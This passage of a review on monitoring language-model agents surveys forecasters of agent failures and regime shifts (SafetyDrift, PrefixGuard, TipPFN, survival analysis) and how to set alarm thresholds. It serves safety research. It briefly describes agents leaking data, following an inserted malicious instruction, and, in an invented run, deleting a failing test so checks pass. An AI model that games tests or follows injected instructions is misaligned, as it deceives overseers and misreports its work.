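With both monitors set to at most 5% false alarms, the one that compared mixes gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation. The other gave 12, because it had nothing to detect during the harmless phase, which was the first 70 steps of the drift. The typical violation therefore came at least 82 steps after the drift began. The 65-step warning came at least 17 steps after the drift began, so it was a late detection of the harmless phase as well as an early forecast of the violation.

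The forecast worked because the researchers had built the simulation so that harm always followed a change in the mix. The simulations without harm had no such change, so the 5% counts only alarms caused by chance fluctuations. Suppose 5 of 100 real runs end in harm after a change in the mix, and the mix also changes in 20 others because the agents move to another part of the task. Only 5 of the 25 alarms would then be correct. The harmless phase must also last long enough for the monitor to detect the change. Detection was easy here because the monitor saw 400 decisions per step. A single agent taking one action per step would need 400 steps to produce as much data.

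The simulated agents also followed fixed rules instead of using language models, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues have not yet compared their measure with a CUSUM. But real agents can have such a phase too, as shown by the two days of forbidden messages before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

In the invented coding run, the detours between steps 121 and 150 could play the same role. A CUSUM of recovery times might detect them before the agent deletes anything, whether or not the agent is approaching a fold.

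## Forecasters trained on past failures

An operator can use logs of failed runs to train a forecaster that estimates, from the steps so far, how likely the current run is to fail. This requires many examples of the failure, but no theory of why agents shift. The forecaster may learn which tasks are hard instead of how runs go wrong.

Training starts with finished runs whose outcome is known. The developer cuts each run after every step, so a 40-step run provides 40 examples. The developer then labels each example by what came next, such as "fails within five steps", and trains a program to predict the label from the steps before the cut.

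### A forecast from three states

The simplest forecaster sorts every step into a few states and counts how often one state follows another. Suppose a coding agent is "safe" while it works inside the "auth" folder, "risky" while it edits files elsewhere, and "violated" once it has deleted a file elsewhere. Past runs give these chances for the next step:

| State now | Safe next | Risky next | Violated next | Run finishes |
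|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 85% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Risky | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |

Let s be the chance that a run now in the safe state ever ends in a violation, and r the same chance for a run in the risky state. Each equals the average of the chances after the next step:

s = 0.85s + 0.10r

r = 0.20s + 0.70r + 0.10

The first equation gives s = 2r/3. Substituting this into the second gives r = 0.6 and s = 0.4, so the eventual risk is 60% from the risky state and 40% from the safe one. Over the next five steps, the risk is only 29% from the risky state and 6% from the safe one. This model is an absorbing Markov chain. It is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present one, and "absorbing" because a run can't leave the violated state.

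The eventual risk depends heavily on how runs end. If the agent could never finish, and that 5% chance were added to the chance of staying safe, both eventual risks would be 100%.

### When the type of task gives the answer

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) used such a chain to forecast data leaks. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, which produced 357 runs of about eight steps each. After each step, their software recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules converted this record into one of five levels, from safe to violated. For example, the level was "violated" if the agent had read sensitive data and then sent an email.

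The monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation within the next few steps exceeds a limit. On 72 test runs, it did far better than the alternatives:

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 45% | 56% |
| Language model judging one step | 53% | 38% |
| Language model that also sees recent steps | 58% | 47% |
| SafetyDrift | 95% | 12% |

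SafetyDrift's alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the judges because they had to detect whether the current action was a violation, not predict a later one.

A larger problem is that the monitor is given the type of task and uses separate transition probabilities for each type. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that raises an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run, whatever the agent does, would catch 97% of the violations across all 357 runs and raise false alarms in 12% of the safe runs. This is about as good as the trained monitor, and the warning comes earlier. The test therefore provides little evidence that the agent's steps helped the monitor forecast violations.

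The labels are also crude because the software recorded that an agent had sent an email but not what the email contained. An email from which the agent had removed all customer data still counted as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. Their finding that every agent eventually commits a violation if left unsupervised follows from a chain in which runs never finish. They note that real agents complete their tasks and stop.

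To see whether the pattern holds for another model, they ran Claude Haiku 19 times. They found similar violation rates for each type of task but did not report how well the monitor worked on these runs. A new type of task would need its own runs and transition probabilities.

### Learning from final outcomes

Most operators have no step-by-step safety labels, but they often know whether a run succeeded. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on these outcomes alone, using about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. Their monitor is a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory after each step and computes a risk score from it. A step counts as dangerous if the run failed and ended at most H steps later. With no limit on H, every step of a failed run counts as dangerous.

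They set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would set off the alarm. The table shows the results for H = 3 and for no limit. "Run left" is the share of the run remaining when the alarm went off, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Caught, H = 3 | False alarms, H = 3 | Run left, H = 3 | Caught, no limit | False alarms, no limit | Run left, no limit |
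|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 7% | 4% | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 12% | 17% | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 9% | 6% | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 10% | 22% | 88% | 11% | 62% |

In one customer-service run, an agent had to get a phone's picture messages working again. The alarm came at step 13 of 20, while the agent was repeating other repairs and had not changed the phone's network mode, which was causing the problem. The seven remaining steps would have been enough for a person to take over.

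PrefixGuard also ranked dangerous steps much better than a language model without special training. Huang and colleagues measured this with average precision, which for random scores roughly equals the share of steps that are dangerous. On TerminalBench with H = 3, where that share was 0.07, PrefixGuard scored 0.56. A DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge, tested on a sample of steps, scored 0.11.

However, every task in the test data also appeared in the training data. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs but only 89 tasks, nearly 400 runs per task. A monitor could learn to recognize the tasks that agents usually fail, much as Bulut's probe recognized hard problems, and raise an alarm near the start. This could explain much of the long lead when H has no limit. On τ²-Bench and TerminalBench, a simpler network that does not track the order of steps ranked runs slightly better than PrefixGuard did. Huang and colleagues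 say they have not measured performance on new tasks or agents.

Labeling every step with the final outcome is also a problem because most steps of a failed run may be ordinary. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the failure in failed conversations and agent runs from five datasets. Only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through.

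Their monitor therefore learns how much each turn matters. It gives each turn a risk and a weight, and adjusts both until the weighted average predicts the outcome. For example, three turns with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 have a weighted average of 0.75, nearly all of it from the last turn. Because the weights depend on the whole run, a second network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The monitor then combines this evidence with an ordinary forecast.

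With the same simple alarm rule, the highest accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on customer-support conversations. It rose less for agents, from 75% to 77% in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and from 93% to 95% in ALFWorld. These figures don't account for how late the alarm comes. Baidya and colleagues report a range of trade-offs between accuracy and earliness instead of a single lead time, and an operator can choose among them without retraining.

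The finished monitor was about as accurate as the best language-model monitor in AppWorld (79% for both) and slightly less accurate in ALFWorld (94% against 97%). But a decision by GPT-5.2 cost at least 1,100 times as much. Developers may have to retrain the monitor when they switch to a new agent or kind of task, and Baidya and colleagues have not tested it on unfamiliar agents.

### Time to the first wrong answer

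Survival analysis estimates how long something lasts before an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. It can also use cases where the event has not happened by the end of the study, since these still give a minimum time. *TIME-TO-INCONSISTENCY* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to chatbots. Nine models answered factual questions, then received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change their answers, for instance by appealing to experts or being rude. The event was a model's first wrong answer after a correct start.

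Let S(t) be the estimated probability that the answers are still correct after turn t. If they are correct now, the risk of a wrong answer within two turns is

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

For example, if S(3) is 0.8 and S(5) is 0.6, the risk at turn 3 is 25%. The monitor raises an alarm when this risk exceeds a threshold.

Of the 88 test conversations that went wrong, 76% triggered an alarm beforehand, a median of two turns ahead. The alarm also went off in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed correct. A simpler alarm, based on how much the messages changed in meaning, caught 62% of the failures and had a false-alarm rate of 32%.

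The forecast relies mostly on the user's messages, the question and the identity of the model, rather than on signs that the model's answers are weakening. Abrupt changes from one message to the next raised the risk sharply, so the monitor partly measures shocks from outside the model. An agent operator could measure such shocks by tracking incoming messages and tool results.

Li and colleagues also conclude that gradual change in the messages protects a model from failure. But their measure adds up the changes over all turns, so it grows for as long as the conversation survives. This may explain some of the apparent protection in their best-performing type of forecasting model, which summarizes each conversation as a whole. They also report that conversations with the most accumulated change failed sooner, which is evidence against a protective effect.

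A first wrong answer may not be a regime shift, since the model might correct itself on the next turn. The study covers one benchmark and eight turns. The forecaster takes the model's identity as an input, so it would need data from any new model.

### Hidden states across repeated runs

An agent may settle on a wrong interpretation early and then work steadily toward a wrong answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in hidden states. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer each of 100 research questions ten times, searching for documents as it went, and measured how similar its hidden states at step 4 were across the ten runs. On questions where the states were more similar, the runs varied less in length (correlation of −0.35).

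A classifier that used only three partial runs per question predicted whether run lengths would vary a lot or a little, with an AUC of 0.81. This test left out the middle 60% of questions, which are the hardest to classify.

The method measures whether an agent has settled on an answer but can't tell whether that answer is wrong. Hidden states didn't predict correct answers (AUCs of 0.34 to 0.56), and similarity was about as high for questions with consistently wrong answers as for those with correct ones. The link with run length disappeared for hard questions. Much of that link may reflect which documents the agent had read, because it vanished once Mehta and Datta controlled for how similar the retrieved texts were.

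The link also appeared in two other models and on another set of questions, but the most informative layer and step varied, so the method needs calibration for each new setting. It also requires several runs of the same task. An operator with only one live run would have to copy it, and could then measure directly how far the copies' actions diverge.

### Learning from simulated tipping points

Real examples of a particular shift may be too rare to train on, but researchers can simulate as many tipping points as they need. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated time series approaching three kinds of bifurcation: fold, Hopf (where a steady state gives way to oscillation), and transcritical (where two states exchange stability). The network learned to estimate the probability that a new series was approaching a tipping point.

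Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) extend this idea with TipPFN, a model they introduced in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. They generated about 120,000 random systems, each containing a small part that could approach one of the same three bifurcations. TipPFN learned to estimate the distance to the bifurcation, from 1 at the starting conditions to 0 at the bifurcation. It can also use example series from the system of interest, labeled with their distances, without retraining.

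The paper's summary mentions 14 test systems, but its detailed results list 15. The table averages the AUCs for those 15 systems over different lead times.

| Test systems | Trend in variance | 2021 network | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, one example | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 simulated, with a bifurcation | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 4 simulated, rate-induced shifts | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
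| 3 with real recordings | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| All 15 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

TipPFN's overall lead over the variance trend was 0.11 without examples and 0.29 with two. But on the real recordings, which cover epileptic seizures, a combustion chamber and Drake and Griffen's water fleas, its lead without examples was only 0.03. Even with two examples, TipPFN did no better than chance on the combustion chamber. Without examples, it also failed on some rate-induced shifts, which its training did not include. In a model of the Atlantic circulation, its AUC was 0.26, so it usually ranked the runs that tipped as safer than the runs that didn't.

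TipPFN also has more information in this comparison. It can use the examples and several signals at once, while the variance trend uses one signal. The 2021 network needs at least 500 values, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch or pad shorter series for it.

Their tests covered physical, biological and social systems, but no language-model agents. TipPFN could technically process an agent's series. It uses at most 128 values at a time and worked with only 16 for the water fleas, so a 200-step run is long enough. To give TipPFN an example, an operator could take an earlier run like the invented one and mark the distance as 1 at step 90, falling to 0 at step 151.

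TipPFN estimates a distance to a bifurcation for any series, even one from an agent that has no bifurcation, so its estimate may not mean anything. Its simulated systems also lack the counts, categories and task phases of an agent's log, so an operator would first need to test it on null runs.

### What each approach can warn of

A forecaster trained on failures can use any pattern that precedes them, whether or not the agent shows critical slowing down. It could learn, for example, that agents often delete files soon after the harness shortens their context. Variance and autocorrelation would give no warning if the deletions followed immediately. The forecaster can also estimate the probability of a failure, which a rising indicator doesn't provide.

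A forecaster trained on past failures can only learn failures that have happened often enough. Violations were common in the SafetyDrift data, where 52% of runs ended in one. But if an agent deletes a test folder in only one run out of 1,000, an operator would need about 100,000 runs to collect 100 examples. In principle, generic indicators and the attention-tipping formula should work without any past failures, though the formula needs the model's internal vectors. In practice, operators still need null runs to set an alarm threshold, and probably some real shifts to find out which signal to track. Even two examples can help a lot, as TipPFN's results show.

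The two approaches also forecast different events. An agent can fail a task without any regime shift, by working steadily on a wrong plan, and it can still pass after a harmful shift. If the agent in the invented run deletes the failing test and the remaining checks succeed, the log may record a success, and a forecaster trained on outcomes would learn that deleting tests is safe. This concern is realistic, since Huang and colleagues found violations in 21 of the 265 successful customer-service runs they checked against five shop rules.

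None of these studies of agents and chatbots labels the step at which a lasting change in behavior began, or compares its forecaster with rolling variance or autocorrelation. A fair comparison would test both on the same runs, with labeled shifts and tasks that were not in the forecaster's training data. Researchers could then add the agent's recovery times to the forecaster's inputs. If this improved its forecasts among runs of the same task, slowing down would provide information that the forecaster was not already getting from the log.

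## Judging a monitor and setting its alarm

A monitor is worth running if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden of acting on its alarms. To find out, an operator has to know when the shifts in past runs began, how often the monitor raises an alarm in runs without a shift, and whether its alarms come early enough to act on.

### Dating the onset

To apply the definition of drift onset by El Hamraoui and colleagues, a rater lists the acceptable ways to do the task, called reference runs, and crosses off each one that the actual run no longer matches. The onset is the step that eliminates the last one. (Read literally, their formula also holds at every earlier step, so the onset has to be the last step that satisfies it.)

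Two raters can follow this procedure and still disagree. In the invented coding run, a lenient rater treats repeated commands as clumsy but acceptable, so the agent's behavior still matches a reference run until it deletes the failing test at step 151, which the rater marks as the onset. A strict rater decides that no acceptable run repeats the same failed command, and dates the onset to step 121. An alarm at step 141 is therefore 10 steps early by the lenient date and 20 steps late by the strict one.

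Neither date shows that the change lasted. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs. The agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that did not decide the outcome. Raters should therefore also require a minimum duration, such as 20 steps without a return to normal work, before labeling a regime shift.

Raters agree less on long runs. Qi and colleagues had three people mark the earliest error responsible for each failure, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. On a similar scale, the three raters in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reached 0.64 before they discussed their answers. Language models can't yet replace human raters on such runs. The most accurate tool Qi and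 colleagues tested on the coding runs, which they built themselves, found the labeled step in only 24% of them.

Raters may also be dating different events. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates three events in 1,184 failed coding runs. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign appeared around step 16. The two raters agreed closely (kappa of 0.78 to 0.94), but both started from the same draft by a language model, which may have brought their answers closer together.

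Raters should date each shift without seeing the monitor's scores, and a study should report the monitor's lead time against each rater's date. The cautious choice is to count an alarm as a forecast only if it precedes the earliest date any rater gives for that shift.

### Rare shifts and false alarms

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain a shift, and that a monitor catches 80% of the shifts and falsely flags 10% of the other runs. It gives 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are right. If p is the share of runs with a shift, h the share of shifts caught and f the share of normal runs flagged, then the share of alarms that are right is

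p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

The alarm is still informative. The probability of a shift is 1% before checking the monitor, about 7% if the alarm sounds, and 0.2% if it doesn't.

The same monitor looks far better in a test where half the runs contain a shift. It would give 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. Expecting the same share of correct alarms in use would be a version of the prosecutor's fallacy. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had a language model read the first part of a run and judge whether the run was already unrecoverable. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but half the runs in the sample had failed. The model caught at most 29% of the failures and falsely flagged 2% to 3% of early stretches from successful runs. At those rates, if only one run in 100 failed, about 10% of its alarms would be right.

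A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more shifts. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* measured this trade-off by simulating three systems, with some runs stable and others approaching collapse. When false alarms were limited to 5% of stable runs, rising variance detected 25% of the collapses in one system and about 5% in the other two, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Detecting 90% of the collapses would have required accepting false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of stable runs in the three systems. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so a study should also report how many shifts the monitor detects at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

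### Checking at every step

False alarms accumulate when a monitor checks a run repeatedly. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 200 independent steps, it flags 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, of normal runs. To flag only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm chance of about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900.

With overlapping windows, the share is usually lower than 87%, but the operator can't work out how much lower from this calculation. As with a CUSUM, setting the threshold from complete null runs is safer. If the operator sets it at the highest score across n null runs, a new, comparable run without a shift has about a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore takes 19 null runs, and a 1% rate takes 99.

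These are averages, and an unlucky set of null runs can give a threshold that is too low. The operator needs further null runs to check it. If none of n further runs sets off the alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a false alarm.

### Null runs of the same task

The null runs also have to come from the same tasks as the runs with shifts, or a monitor can score well just by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* scored each run in a large collection of coding runs by its task's failure rate, ignoring what the agent did, and reached an AUC of 0.945.

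When the study compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55. The study also used recorded runs to test whether stopping an agent early would free enough computation to solve more tasks. In the main test, a monitor needed a within-task AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to achieve this.

The comparison has to use the same step number in each run. Comparing runs at 25% completion reveals how long each will last, which is information a live monitor doesn't have. One monitor scored 0.63 at the 25% mark but only 0.57 at a fixed turn, with about the same amount of the run available in both cases.

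### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let L be the loss from a shift, e the share of that loss a response prevents, and c the cost of the response. If a run has a probability p of shifting, the response is worthwhile when p·e·L is greater than c, or

p > c/(e·L)

Suppose pausing the agent costs $5 in delay and an engineer's review of the run costs $20, so c is $25. A shift costs $2,000, and the pause prevents 70% of that loss on average, or $1,400. The threshold is 25/1,400, or 1.8%, so an alarm that is right only 7% of the time is worth acting on. The table compares two settings of one monitor over 1,000 runs, 10 of which contain a shift.

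| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Net saving if a shift costs $2,000 | Net saving if a shift costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 10% of normal runs | 8 | 99 | $8,525 | −$1,555 |
| Catches 40%, flags 1% of normal runs | 4 | 10 | $5,250 | $210 |

The sensitive setting is better only when shifts do enough harm that catching more of them justifies the work of handling its alarms, most of which are false.

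A monitor should also do better than a cheap precaution taken in every run. Suppose that copying the agent's files and running an automatic check costs $1 per run and prevents 30% of the loss. If each shift costs $2,000, doing this in all 1,000 runs saves a net $5,000 without a monitor, nearly as much as the strict setting saves.

False alarms waste reviewers' time, and intervening on them can disrupt runs that would have succeeded. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* cites a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor predicted failures well but could still lower the success rate this way. Reviewers may also stop paying attention, and one who sees 99 false alarms for every 8 true ones may start approving everything. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that having an operator present does not guarantee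 human oversight.

### Reporting lead time

A monitor's lead time means little without its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time but is useless.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) evaluates monitors of model training, where a failure can waste much of the computing budget. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of failures, with a median lead time of 60% of the budget. This ranking excluded a monitor based on a quantity that was also used to label 38 of the 100 failures. Such a monitor partly repeats the label instead of predicting it. An agent study would have the same problem if it defined a shift by a rise in errors and then tested an error count as a warning.

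A monitor can also score high on accuracy yet give little warning. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested had a median lead time of zero, and it flagged only 4% to 9% of failures before the run became unrecoverable.

The most useful measure is the share of all shifts that a monitor catches early enough for the planned response, at a stated false-alarm rate. Median lead time, if calculated only over the shifts the monitor caught, can increase because the monitor misses the harder ones. The lead time needed depends on who responds. An agent working at the pace of the one that waited for Alex Turner would take about 67 steps during a 15-minute human review, so the harness would have to pause it first.

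The forecast should also state the period it covers, such as "a shift within the next 20 steps". Ashwin and colleagues tested forecasts over different periods, using 100 simulations that tipped within the period and 100 that did not. Even in their simplest case, the forecasts became much less accurate as the period grew.

### From logging to restoring

A monitor can trigger different responses at different levels of risk. This table extends the example of a $2,000 shift, using invented costs and effects.

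| Response | Cost | Loss prevented | Best choice when the chance of a shift is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the score | $0 | 0% | Below 0.2% |
| Copy the files and run an automatic check | $1 | 30% | 0.2% to 3% |
| Pause for human review | $25 | 70% | 3% to 44% |
| Return to a saved point | $200 | 90% | Above 44% |

Each boundary is the probability at which two neighboring responses are equally good. For example, a pause saves 1,400p − 25 dollars on average and a check saves 600p − 1, so the pause is better when p exceeds 3%. To use such a table, the operator has to convert the monitor's score into a probability by finding what fraction of past runs with a similar score went on to shift.

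An automatic check is most useful if it looks at evidence the agent has ignored. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and that in most of these runs no agent acted on it. The check could be a second language model that compares the agent's claims with its tool results. This model needn't run at every step, but it may miss many failures if it doesn't. In simulations by Dubey, calling such a model only after a lightweight monitor flagged a possible problem used 6% as many calls as checking every step, but caught only 43% as many failures.

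During a pause, the harness can block changes to files and accounts while a person reads the log.

The system that El Hamraoui and colleagues built returns an agent to a saved point only if the agent has only read data since the suspected onset of a shift, because going back can't undo changes outside the agent. To find the right point, the system searches backward from the onset until several steps in a row are on task. In a test on 40 tasks, inserting a malicious instruction cut the success rate from 35% to zero, and returning to an earlier step raised it to 28%. However, the system relies on an outside source for the suspected onset, so an error there could send the agent back to the wrong point.

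A short explanation of what went wrong seems to be enough for the restored agent. In Dubey's repair test, giving agents the failed check's detailed findings, which often included the correct total, worked no better than just naming the check (36% versus 45%).

### A test that could settle the question

To find out whether slowing-down indicators help, researchers could use an agent that answers a constant stream of similar support tickets. The control parameter is the number of open tickets it has to keep track of. At each step, the harness picks ten open tickets at random and compares the agent's record of them with the true status. The share it gets wrong is the signal. A shift could mean that the agent closes tickets without reading them for at least 50 steps and continues after a reminder. Researchers would compare four groups of runs:

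| Open tickets | Outcome | What we would expect if agents slow down before a fold |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly increase | The agent shifts | Variance and autocorrelation rise beforehand |
| Slowly increase in the same way | No shift | Both rise, perhaps less |
| Stay constant | No shift | No rise |
| Stay constant | A misleading message causes a shift at a random step | No rise before the message |

The runs with constant load show whether the indicators rise at all. The shocks are messages sent at random, so the indicators should not rise before them. If they do, they are probably responding to something else, such as the growing length of the run.

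The most important comparison is between runs with the same increase in load. An operator already knows how many tickets are open, so a monitor that only detects the load adds nothing. Researchers could choose a final load at which about half the runs shift, then test whether the indicators were higher beforehand in the runs that shifted. If an agent's stability depends only on its load, the indicators won't be higher in those runs and can't help, so the operator would do better to limit the number of tickets.

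Each run without a shift needs a comparison step, which can be the step where the shift began in another run on the same task. The monitors would receive only the data up to ten steps before that step.

Researchers should fix the signal, window, method of removing trends, alarm rule and number of runs before collecting the data. Shifts should come no earlier than about step 500 to give the study enough statistical power. With 100 runs in each group, an AUC of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so telling apart two monitors with similar scores would take more runs. A pilot should check that shifts are common enough. Dubey's planned study of invented figures needed at least ten cases, but 55 runs produced only two.

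A test should compare variance and autocorrelation, on the same runs, with the plain average of the signal, a CUSUM of the signal, and a trained forecaster such as Huang and colleagues' or Baidya and colleagues'. The test would set each monitor's threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of the runs without a shift, then measure the share of shifts the monitor catches at least ten steps ahead. If the average error rate catches as many shifts as the variance does, operators don't need the variance.

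The indicators could fail because the agent's recovery doesn't slow as the load grows, or because it does slow but a single run contains too little data to show it. Researchers can tell which by disturbing saved copies of the agent at several loads and measuring how quickly they recover.

Researchers should run the final comparison on tasks and at least one model that they did not use to choose the settings or train the forecaster. A result from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. Across 17 models in *Disentangling Task Difficulty*, the AUC for predicting failure within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Researchers should report each monitor's performance on the new model twice, first with the monitor's old threshold and then with a threshold set from the new model's null runs.

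Even good test results go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories between sessions can change from one week to the next without any update. They propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a monitor, this means collecting new null runs after every change to the model or harness, and at regular intervals if the agent keeps memories.
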